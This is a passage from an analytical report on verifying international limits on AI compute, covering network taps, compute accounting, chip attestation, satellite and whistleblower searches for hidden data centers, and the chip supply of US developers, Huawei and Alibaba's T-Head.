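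Network taps copy the data that passes between machines. They give much more detail than power sensors but produce far too much data to store. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on a server's outside connection might copy 100 gigabytes a second, while links between individual chips carry a terabyte a second or more. If the example firm put one 100-gigabyte-a-second tap on each of its 16,000 racks, the taps would produce about 138 million terabytes a day. They would have to keep random samples or process the data as it arrived.

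Taps on a rack's outside connections would miss everything that happens inside the rack. To see traffic between the chips there, engineers would have to modify some of the fastest and most closely guarded parts of the machine. Google and Amazon design those parts themselves and could add a connection for a tap in a future generation, while Nvidia's customers would have to persuade Nvidia to add one. But the verifying body would then depend on a connection designed by the developer it was checking.

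### Adding up the fleet's work

Baker and colleagues combine these methods in a framework with six layers of verification. Three layers are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors backed by recomputation. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance without the others, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

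Each layer has to establish that declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that declared chips did no undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared chips. A developer can cheat on whichever of these the verifying body checks least well. The framework covers computing by thousands of chips over several months, so it should handle the firm's 51,200 chips but isn't designed to find 320.

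Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting to detect undeclared work on declared chips. The verifying body compares the total work the chips have done with the work the developer has declared and proved. This is difficult because a chip's useful work can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of its peak, depending on the task, the hardware and the quality of the programming. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this variation.

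The verifying body can assume that the developer's programs are efficient and calculate how many chip-hours they should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the peak that goes into useful work. Suppose the example firm says its programs achieve 38 percent when they achieve 40. That difference of two percentage points lets it finish all its declared work on 95 percent of its chips and use the other 51,200 for the entire secret run.

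To prevent this, the verifying body could assume a higher utilization, but it might then accuse an honest firm. If it assumed 45 percent and the firm achieved only 40, about 114,000 chips' worth of work would seem to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers become more efficient, though it would be unusual for a rival government to offer such help. Utilization would be especially difficult to estimate for in-house chips. Many companies have measured how well AI programs run on Nvidia GPUs, but the developer of an in-house chip may be the only one with good figures for it. If the developer secretly improved its software, it would have spare capacity that outsiders didn't know about.

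The verifying body can also estimate the work from a power meter, by multiplying the energy used by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. That number changes with the chip's temperature, clock speed and task. Training programs also often repeat calculations because that is quicker than fetching the earlier results from memory. If a chip performs 120 operations for every 100 that the model needs, the developer has to show that the other 20 were repeats and not part of another job. The agreement could limit such repeats, though this would slow training somewhat.

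The third method compares the detailed pattern of power or network traffic with what the declared job should produce, and counts only the hours that match. It doesn't require an estimate of utilization. A developer might still be able to do the declared job faster while preserving its pattern, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to test how feasible that is.

The methods can support each other. For example, if the firm found a faster way to run its declared jobs, the power patterns of those jobs might change. But Baker and colleagues expect sensors to leave significant margins of error. They conclude that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on several problems, including predicting a job's best possible speed, detecting programs written to defeat a rerun check, and working out from tapped data what a cluster did.

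Accurate totals would still not be enough to verify some agreements. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that a verifier can learn little about which models a country runs, or why, from the number of training operations or the split between training and inference. Checking a rule that allowed only approved models would require evidence about individual jobs. Totals are more useful for checking a simple cap on training, but only if the parties have agreed on what counts as training.

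### When the developer wrote the chip's software

Chips could also record their own work. In the first of the six layers, each chip would sign certificates that identify the program and data used to produce a model or an answer. These certificates would be more precise than any outside sensor, but they depend on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware (its basic software).

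The chip's designer normally approves its firmware, and the designer of a TPU is Google, the company under inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that the designer could give up this power by canceling its digital keys and letting the verifying body approve the firmware instead. This wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the first piece of firmware reports on itself, and that report could be false. Inspectors might have to take sample chips apart and read the memory that stores this firmware. Security features on ordinary processors have a poor record even when nobody built in a weakness on purpose. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such features in 2024.

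The compiler, which translates a developer's program into instructions for the chip, is another weak point. Google also writes the main compiler for its TPUs. The declared program could be innocent while the compiled version did something else. A verifying body that reran the declared program on the same kind of chip with the same compiler might reproduce the deception and record a match.

A rerun on different hardware would avoid this, but somebody would have to adapt the program, and the results would differ slightly. Software could imitate the chip instead. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing, so rerunning one minute's work would take as much as a week of normal computing. That would be practical only for very small samples.

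Google's own efficiency measure suggests a partial solution to the problem of counting operations. Wongpanich and colleagues use the structure of the model, before the compiler changes anything, to calculate how many operations a job needs. A verifying body could do the same calculation without trusting the compiler. It would then know how much work the declared job required, but not whether the chips had done anything else.

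Cankaya's design is meant to work without trusting complicated chips. It assumes that a country can't trust any chip it didn't make itself, even after an inspection. Simple network taps would hash the data entering and leaving the machines. The developer would keep the data, and the verifying body would later choose samples to be rerun in a room with no outside connections. Separate devices from different suppliers would repeat the important steps and compare their results. Very simple devices would control what information left the room.

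This design suits in-house fleets well because it doesn't require trusting the TPU or Trainium chips themselves. It relies on guards, cameras, correct wiring and no data bypassing the taps. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The example firm's chips alone cost $12.3 billion, so 1 percent would be $123 million. The design is a working draft, and its author asks security experts to look for mistakes.

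### The 2026 pilots

Amodo's pilot combines its reruns with network taps. The firm is also working on wiping chips' memory and on analyzing their power use. The firm says a finished system might verify, for example, that a cluster is only running models or that a training run follows an agreed program. Its description of the pilot includes no results.

Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial on two servers with eight H100s each. The verification equipment is meant to establish where the chips are, whether their activity matches a signed list of jobs, and which model they have loaded. A separate circuit board starts before the server, checks the server's firmware and signs the power readings. Other devices limit network traffic and record measurements of it, but not its contents. Independent attackers will try to fake power readings, send data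 over hidden channels and tamper with the hardware.

Lucid has published targets but no results yet. It aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent of H100 benchmarks. If a system's estimates for the example firm were consistently 10 percent too low, they would leave out the work of 102,400 chips, twice as many as the secret run needs. Random errors would mostly cancel out over a large fleet, so the test results should show how much of the error is random.

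The example firm has 64,000 times as many chips as Lucid's trial. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators, and that its system isn't good enough for a treaty. It plans to spend 18 months getting the system to withstand a serious attack. It also cites a review by Amodo, which found that work on secure recomputation servers, correct tap installation and physical audits was behind schedule, and that attack tests of recomputation hadn't started.

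A similar trial on one rack of TPUs or Trainium chips would show how much harder verification becomes when the operator also wrote the firmware and compiler. Google or Amazon could host the trial without opening a whole data center. Outside attackers should get the same freedom that Lucid gives them.

### Chips that nobody can check

The draft treaty lists almost all of these methods, including inspectors, cameras, sensors, reruns and features inside the chips, and lets its technical body choose among them. If the body decides the methods can't rule out banned uses, the chips must be powered off, and inspectors must confirm they stay off. Scher and colleagues think operators would have to accept continuous monitoring on site or shut their chips down until better technology is ready. They point out that every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States already has two resident government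 inspectors.

In a mixed fleet, this rule could stop search and advertising along with frontier training. Developers and their users would oppose it. The parties would probably have to allow some work before they could check it well, perhaps by running serving halls with slow links between racks while keeping the training halls off.

Even then, the verifying body would mainly be looking for new models. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research toward a more powerful successor. They judged that the models of August 2025 weren't obviously capable of much such research, and warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. OpenAI and Anthropic now use their models for a growing share of their own research, so an agreement that covered only training would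 miss some of the work it was meant to slow.

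## Searching for undeclared chips and sites

Supplier records may show that chips are missing but not where they went. Suppose the records imply that the example firm received 1,075,200 chips, while inspectors have found only the 1,024,000 it declared. The other 51,200 would fill 800 racks and draw about 51 megawatts. The firm could have squeezed them into its ten declared sites, built a secret data center for them or scattered them in small groups around the country.

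Those 51 megawatts are only 5 percent of the firm's declared load, but they would be conspicuous at a site of their own. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate from 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, which was probably an undercount. What each kind of evidence could reveal depends on where the chips are:

| Evidence | Extra racks at declared sites | One secret 51-megawatt site | Hundreds of small groups |
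|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Construction, cooling equipment, substations | Nothing |
| Thermal images | Nothing beyond the site's usual heat | A building that stays warm day and night | Too little heat to notice |
| Electricity records | A rise too small to stand out | A large, steady load | Ordinary business customers |
| Construction permits | Perhaps a bigger power connection | Generators, floor plans and owner, if the firm filed honestly | Usually nothing |
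| Customs data | Total imports, not where they went | The same, plus chillers and transformers | Total imports, not where they went |
| Network traffic | Nothing unusual | Very little, if the site works alone | Regular exchanges between groups |
| Staff reports, interviews and intelligence | Technicians who installed the racks | Builders, operators and researchers | Technicians who travel between groups |

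### Extra racks at declared sites

Electricity bills would be little help in finding 5,120 extra chips at each declared site. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site built for 102 megawatts might therefore average between 61 and 82 megawatts, and the extra chips would add at most 5 megawatts.

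Estimates from satellite images are even less precise. Epoch AI calculates a data center's power from the number and size of its cooling units. Where it had another figure for comparison, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure, even after it had adjusted its model using the same data. For one of the firm's sites, that range would be 79 to 121 megawatts.

Inspectors would be much more likely to find unregistered racks by walking through the sites. If each site had 80 unregistered racks among its 1,600 registered ones, checking seven racks picked at random from the floor of every site would give a 97 percent chance of finding at least one unregistered rack. To avoid detection, the firm would have to hide the racks behind a false wall, which inspectors could find by measuring the building and comparing it with its plans.

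### One secret data center

A 51-megawatt site is easily large enough to find in satellite images, as long as nobody disguises it. In a 2025 test reported by Koopmanschap and Barten, software by the researcher Joshua Clymer searched satellite images for data centers. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small and didn't include deliberate concealment. A search of a whole country could also produce many false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 places to check.

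Cooling equipment is the main clue to an undeclared data center. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor but usually has large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At 1 megawatt, a data center's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. The 10,240-chip site from earlier sections, at about 10 megawatts, would be about the smallest that Clymer's software could find.

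Epoch AI's public survey shows what open sources can do on a larger scale. It covers 96 data centers, which Epoch AI estimates have 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, so the remaining share doesn't measure how often open-source searches fail. But most of the sites it found had been documented in news reports, company statements or permits. An intelligence agency could probably find more of the ordinary sites, but the survey's coverage is little evidence of whether anyone could find a site that its owner had tried to hide.

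The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the US think tank SCSP, found more than 750 exaflops of projected capacity in China, seven times the official target for 2025. The report gives inspectors places to look, but a projected data center may never receive any chips.

Finding a building is easier than working out what is in it. Epoch AI initially estimated Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a site of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI calculated a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, compared with a published figure of 300.

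In-house chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of computing equipment, with the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s, and that it uses four types of TPU. Epoch AI expects the site's computing capacity per megawatt to be 2.7 times as high by 2028. An outsider who knew the site's power but guessed the wrong generation of chip could therefore badly misjudge its computing capacity.

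Amazon's standard data centers are a bigger problem for this method. They have no obvious cooling fans outside, and each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, so one or two might hold all 51,200 missing chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly. But a developer that designs its own accelerators could keep using it by choosing chips that produce less heat and spreading them out.

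The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction at known sites than for finding data centers from scratch. For example, in April 2025 the company building the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build, which leaves plenty of time to photograph a new one. Satellite images would reveal much less if a firm had finished its secret site before the agreement or converted an old factory.

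Thermal images can show whether a building is in use. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) published one of a bitcoin miner's data center in Texas, with detail down to 3.5 meters. A secret AI site could pass as a bitcoin mine, since both run hot all day. Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, so the secret site would be small for a mine. Records could still give inspectors a list of places to visit if the utility reported its figures honestly, but a firm could avoid the utility by generating its own power.

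American construction permits can help identify data centers. Data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. But a secret training site could operate without backup power, because an interrupted run can resume from its last saved copy. Local governments also differ in what they publish. A large building without the usual permits would be worth inspecting.

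Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data for imports of AI hardware far beyond what declared sites need. This would work better against a small buyer than against the example firm, which buys equipment for a million chips and could pass off another 5 percent as spares or early deliveries. Chips made domestically would not appear in import data. Network traffic might reveal even less, because a finished model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, which someone could carry out on a portable drive.

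A determined state could hide a data center underground or even underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) studied a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and found that its heat would rarely show at the surface except in calm, shallow water. A microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to hear it, probably inside that state's territorial waters, and might pick up only a hum like that of a wind farm or a ship's generator.

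Building and repairing such a site would be much harder to hide. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cable, and others can track them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At that rate, a run on 51,200 chips would stop about once an hour, and some repairs need a person to unplug or clean parts. Teague and colleagues think a cheater would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already have ways to detect underground construction, which they could use to look for data centers.

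Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site holding the missing 51,200 chips would be in the middle of that range, so a search that found nothing would be weak evidence that the site didn't exist.

### Hundreds of small groups

About 100 accelerators fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. The firm could put its missing chips in 512 containers, each drawing about 100 kilowatts. Millions of businesses use that much electricity, so neither satellites nor power records would help find them.

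These containers would still exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. For each group to look permitted if found, the firm would need more than 3,400 groups of 15 chips. If its chips had as much memory as Google's Ironwood, the draft's memory limit would allow only six per group, and the firm would need more than 8,500 groups.

MIRI added the memory limit after simulating training over ordinary internet connections, according to its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). In the simulation, the limit nearly doubled a cheat's costs and required five times as many sites. MIRI, which wrote the draft treaty, thinks an illicit training network would need tens of thousands of sites and couldn't stay secret. This is plausible, but it comes from a simulation, and nobody has tried to find a real network like this.

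Unlike an isolated site, dispersed groups of chips have to communicate, so inspectors who found one group might be able to trace others through its traffic, even if a cheat encrypted the traffic and mixed it with decoys. The traffic would be lighter if the groups only produced attempts for reinforcement learning.

Maintenance is probably the bigger weakness. If 2 percent of the chips failed each year, technicians would have to replace about three a day at sites all over the country. Each site would need a landlord, an electricity contract and an internet connection. Splitting the chips into small groups therefore involves the most people, even though it makes the chips hardest to see from outside.

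### Who would know

A merchant chip may pass through a distributor, a shipping company and a cloud provider before anyone uses it, and a customer may notice if it disappears. An in-house chip can go straight from the server maker to the developer's own warehouse, and if only the developer's staff use it, there are no outside customers to notice that it is missing. The developer also has its own technicians, spare parts and private network, which it could use to run a secret site without attracting much attention.

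But a vertically integrated developer has more people inside the company who might notice a hidden site. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain the data centers. A hidden site would also involve chip suppliers, construction workers, and finance and legal staff. Many of them would know only a small part of the plan, such as a delivery address.

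The number of people matters a great deal. If 500 people knew about the site, and each independently had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92 percent.

With only 50 people, the chance would be 22 percent. The 0.5 percent figure is invented, and a careful cheat would choose people less likely to talk. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs. A developer could automate much of the research before it could replace the electricians.

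Interviews could reach people who would never volunteer a report. Suppose 40 of the firm's 2,000 technicians had worked at the secret site. Interviewing 150 at random would give about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. That person might lie, and the firm might have left all 40 off the staff list. To find missing names, interviewers could check the list against social media and ask technicians about their colleagues.

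Many employees may not know they have seen a violation, so Baker and colleagues suggest showing them the parts of their employer's declaration that relate to their own work. A technician who had installed 1,680 racks would notice a declaration of 1,600. Employees would read these parts on a computer that both sides supervise without seeing the screen. The verifying body would compare a hash of the file with the official declaration to make sure the employee had seen the same version.

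AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. It argues that most of these companies already record their employees' screens, keystrokes and the jobs they run. Those records might mention an undeclared cluster, though a careful cheat would keep the secret project on separate computers. Companies would also object far more strongly to this than to inspectors counting racks.

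### Whistleblowers and the governments they live under

Rewards can be very large. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million for information that led to a $415 million settlement with the bank Merrill Lynch in 2016 over its misuse of customers' money. At $12,000 each, the example firm's missing chips would have cost about $614 million. If the firm were fined that amount, the same rule would give a whistleblower between $61 million and $184 million. To discourage false accusations, the verifying body could pay only after confirming a report.

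Whistleblowing should work best when a company is cheating without its government's knowledge. If the government is behind the secret site, no national regulator is likely to fine the company or protect the person who exposed it. The parties would need a shared fund for rewards, and other countries would have to offer asylum. An employee would probably want that offer to include family members.

Whistleblowers also need a safe way to report, and anonymous websites offer little protection to someone whose computer the state has compromised. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifying body controls. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. The researchers acknowledge that strict secrecy and loyal staff might still defeat the program.

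An employee in China might have more to fear from such a visit than one in the United States, although an American on a classified project could face prosecution too. If the program worked much better in one country, that country's government would worry that only its own violations would be discovered, and it might be reluctant to sign.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that world leaders publicly declare that taking part in covert AI development is a serious offense, even for people following orders. It also suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit researchers or rent chips for a secret project. Stings could make people running a real secret project and the people they approach more suspicious of each other. But inspectors who ran stings in a rival country would look a lot like spies, so each government would probably have to run its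 own.

National intelligence agencies can search for undeclared sites without the other side's permission by recruiting informants, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. A country with weak intelligence services might have to rely on the US and China to watch each other. An agency that found a secret site might refuse to explain how, to protect its source. The accused government could then call the evidence invented, so inspectors would need the right to visit the site.

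## How verifiable US and Chinese in-house fleets are

Some of these methods would be more informative in the United States, and others in China. American developers leave more public traces, but their fleets are so large that a small percentage error in estimating them could leave many chips uncounted. Chinese developers publish less and increasingly buy from suppliers under their own government, but they have far fewer chips to hide.

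The table compares four American developers with Huawei and Alibaba, whose chip subsidiary is called T-Head.

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | Meta | Huawei | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | TPU | Trainium | Maia | MTIA | Ascend | Zhenwu |
| Designer | Google, with Broadcom and MediaTek | Amazon's Annapurna Labs, with Marvell | Microsoft, with Marvell | Meta, with Broadcom | Huawei's HiSilicon | Alibaba's T-Head |
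| Foundry | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | SMIC, earlier also TSMC | Not officially named |
| Memory | Big three HBM makers | Big three | Big three | Big three | Old foreign stocks, Chinese makers, unnamed sources | Not officially named |
| Main users | Google, cloud customers | Amazon, Anthropic, other cloud customers | Microsoft | Meta | Huawei, Chinese AI and internet companies | Alibaba, over 400 customers |
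| Outside sales | Small but growing | Mostly rental | None known | None known | Large | Yes, share unclear |
| Published accounts | Quarterly US filings | Quarterly US filings | Quarterly US filings | Quarterly US filings | Annual report | US and Hong Kong filings |
| Ownership | Public shareholders | Public shareholders | Public shareholders | Public shareholders | Employees, through a trade union | Public shareholders |
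| Visible sites | Omaha and others | Project Rainier, Indiana | Fairwater, Wisconsin | Hyperion, Louisiana | Own cloud sites, customers' sites | Own cloud sites, customers' sites |

Microsoft and Meta are probably the easiest of the six to check now, because in-house chips are a small part of their fleets. Epoch AI notes that both rely primarily on Nvidia, and estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 and Meta for about 13 percent. Nvidia's records would cover most of their AI hardware. Google and Amazon are harder to check, but all four companies use the same foundry and memory makers, so a verifier with access to those suppliers could check all four fleets.

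Huawei and Alibaba are quite different. Caixin Global's *Alibaba's New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026) describes Alibaba as only the second company, after Google, with its own language models, cloud service and AI chips. Huawei also has all three, but it is closer to a chip seller like Nvidia that also runs a cloud business, because it sells accelerators to many other companies.

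### What "state-linked" means

People often call Chinese chip companies state-linked without saying whether they mean that the state owns shares, provides money or can give orders.

Huawei's employees own almost all of the company through a trade union committee, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds about 1 percent or less. It has no state shareholder in the usual sense, but some scholars doubt that the employees have real control, because Chinese trade unions belong to an official national federation. Huawei also works with local governments, and is reportedly building a memory plant with the city of Shenzhen and the memory maker SwaySure (it-daily, *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure*).

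SMIC, Huawei's foundry, is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and its largest shareholders include state investors. CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, started in 2016 with money from the city of Hefei, and SemiAnalysis reported that it would list on Shanghai's STAR Market. A city that wants its factory to grow may have different interests from a ministry in Beijing that has to keep an agreement.

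Private investors around the world own most of Alibaba. *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes T-Head as wholly owned by Alibaba. State investors have taken small stakes with special rights in some of Alibaba's media businesses, but there is no public sign that they hold such a stake in T-Head.

The Chinese government can influence any of these companies without owning shares. A 2017 law requires all Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work, so a verifier would have to assume that any of them could falsify records under orders. Some would have to deceive more outsiders than others. Alibaba has foreign shareholders and an auditor that American regulators can inspect, while Huawei's shares aren't publicly traded.

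An agreement should define the term by who controls the supplier, and apply that definition to both sides. The US government has owned about a tenth of Intel since 2025, so a rule that treated every supplier with a state shareholder as untrustworthy would also cover Intel's foundry business.

### Who ends up with Huawei's and T-Head's chips

Huawei is only partly an in-house case because it also sells its chips to other companies. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei is the largest domestic chip supplier to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data center under construction in Inner Mongolia. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were reportedly among the first customers for the older Ascend 910C, according to TrendForce (2025).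 Another TrendForce article (2025) says Huawei reportedly planned to sell the Ascend 950 in South Korea in 2026.

Each of these sales produces an invoice. Huawei reportedly charges 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, so DeepSeek's order would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion. With that much money at stake, DeepSeek would count the chips carefully, and a verifier could compare its count with Huawei's. This comparison is weaker evidence than one between Google and TSMC because Huawei and DeepSeek answer to the same government, but it would still reveal fraud by Huawei if DeepSeek weren't involved.

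Huawei's in-house fleet consists of the Ascend chips it keeps for its cloud service and its own models. Huawei doesn't publish how many it keeps, and Epoch AI attributes all Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group.

In-house designs are a minority of the Chinese market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports a forecast that chips designed by Chinese internet companies will make up 23 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026. Domestic suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, would have 56 percent, and foreign suppliers 21 percent. These suppliers sell their chips to other companies, although Huawei also keeps some.

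T-Head is closer to a true in-house case, and its output is harder to divide between Alibaba's own use and outside customers. Alibaba has disclosed that T-Head had delivered 470,000 chips by February 2026, and more than 60 percent of its chips reportedly serve commercial customers (TrendForce 2026, citing EE Times China for both figures). That would be at least 282,000 chips for outside customers and at most 188,000 for Alibaba.

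However, a chip that serves an outsider may still belong to Alibaba. SMM's *T-Head's Self-Developed AI Chips Gain Traction in Auto Industry* (2026) reports that Alibaba had more than 100,000 Zhenwu cards on its public cloud by May. If the 282,000 chips include those 100,000, up to about 180,000 serve customers some other way. They could be in customers' own buildings or in private systems that Alibaba owns and runs for them. The public figures show that outsiders use most of T-Head's chips, but not how many chips Alibaba has sold.

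According to TrendForce, the total had reached 560,000 chips and more than 400 customers, including China Telecom and the carmaker FAW, by a company event in May. That is 90,000 more chips than about three months earlier. The division may also be changing, as TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. Two more T-Head chips are due to enter mass production in 2027. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) quotes Alibaba's chief executive as saying that domestic computing power is developing faster than the company expected.

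A stock market listing could clear up much of this. Alibaba is reportedly working toward spinning off T-Head, according to Cao (2026), *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet*. A company that goes public normally has to disclose its sales to its parent, which would separate Alibaba's purchases from those of other customers.

### How many accelerators Huawei makes

In the most detailed recent estimate, made after Huawei presented its chip roadmap in 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship that year. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share would be at most 6 percent.

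Epoch AI calls memory the limiting part and adds up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024 and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

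The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. But half of the total is the 950PR figure, which comes from a press report about Huawei's plans, so the two numbers are not fully independent. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had earlier forecast that Huawei would make millions of chips in a single year. Some of the gap between that forecast and the total may come from counting dies instead of packages, since each 910C contains two large processor dies.

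The stockpile estimate depends on a guess about how much of the memory Huawei got. Epoch AI starts with about 13 million foreign 16-gigabyte HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before US export controls took effect. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, subtracts what Huawei has used since, and allows for 20 percent losses in packaging. That leaves enough memory for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs at the start of 2026. The same calculation gives 150,000 if Huawei got 70 percent of the stacks and 410,000 if it got 90 percent.

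T-Head's shipments are a reason to suspect that Epoch AI's assumption of 80 percent is too high. If each of T-Head's first 470,000 chips had 96 gigabytes of HBM, as the Zhenwu 810E reportedly does, they needed about 2.8 million 16-gigabyte stacks. Epoch AI's assumption leaves only 2.6 million for all Chinese companies other than Huawei combined. T-Head may have bought memory earlier or from other sources, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. A verifier with Huawei's and T-Head's purchase records could settle the question quickly.

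Smuggling is even harder to estimate. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung memory of supplying China. Epoch AI estimates the amount by converting the unusual part of the distributors' published revenue into gigabytes at an assumed price, but calls the result highly speculative. The distributors' delivery records would be much better evidence, if an agreement could provide access to them.

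Huawei brands its newest memory as its own but has not disclosed where or how it is made, according to TrendForce. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports only small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, which would need 960,000 working stacks at four per chip. Either Chinese factories make more HBM than outsiders can see, or Huawei is using foreign memory, or it will make fewer chips than Epoch AI expects.

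Inspectors could narrow this down by buying some 950DTs and opening them. A teardown of the 910C showed processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

SMIC's capacity has less effect on the 2026 estimate, because Epoch AI expects memory to run out first. Huawei seems to have designed the 950 around SMIC's limits. The chip has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each, compared with about 665 for each of the 910C's two, and smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. A standard wafer fits roughly 140 of the smaller dies, so it would supply 28 chips if 40 percent of the dies worked and 42 if 60 percent did. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table would need about 38,000 wafers at the lower yield or 25,000 at the higher one. A verifier who knew SMIC's wafer count but not its yield could therefore overestimate the number of chips by half.

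Huawei also had a stock of foreign dies. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo. Epoch AI's model assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign parts in 2026. If Huawei had instead set aside 4 percent of the HBM it still had in January, that reserve would be enough for more than 10,240 Ascend 910Cs, and a count of current production would not reveal it.

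### What American openness is worth

More people can force information out of American developers than out of Chinese ones. An executive who misleads investors risks prosecution and lawsuits, and an opponent in court can demand internal documents. Reporters and local residents read permit applications, and employees talk to the press. Epoch AI could estimate Amazon's Trainium2 fleet much better after Amazon gave investors a total, while Epoch AI has to base its historical figures for Huawei entirely on other analysts' estimates.

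These sources are good at revealing that something large exists but much less useful for counting chips. Securities law requires companies to disclose information that matters to investors, which usually doesn't include the number of TPUs in a building. Amazon chose to publish its total and could stop at any time.

Chinese companies' accounts are sometimes more informative. Cambricon, a listed Chinese chip designer, states in its annual report how many units it produced and sold. The American cloud companies don't routinely publish similar figures for their in-house chips. If T-Head listed in mainland China, it might have to publish them. State-owned companies often buy through public tenders, which can also help. T-Head's customers include the power company State Grid and China Telecom, so some of its sales may appear in tender notices.

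American openness would also be less useful in the case that matters most, a secret site run by the US government. The government could classify the contracts and keep the documents out of court. Journalists and employees could still expose the site, and that risk would probably be greater than the one the Chinese government would face.

### How tightly scarce parts limit China

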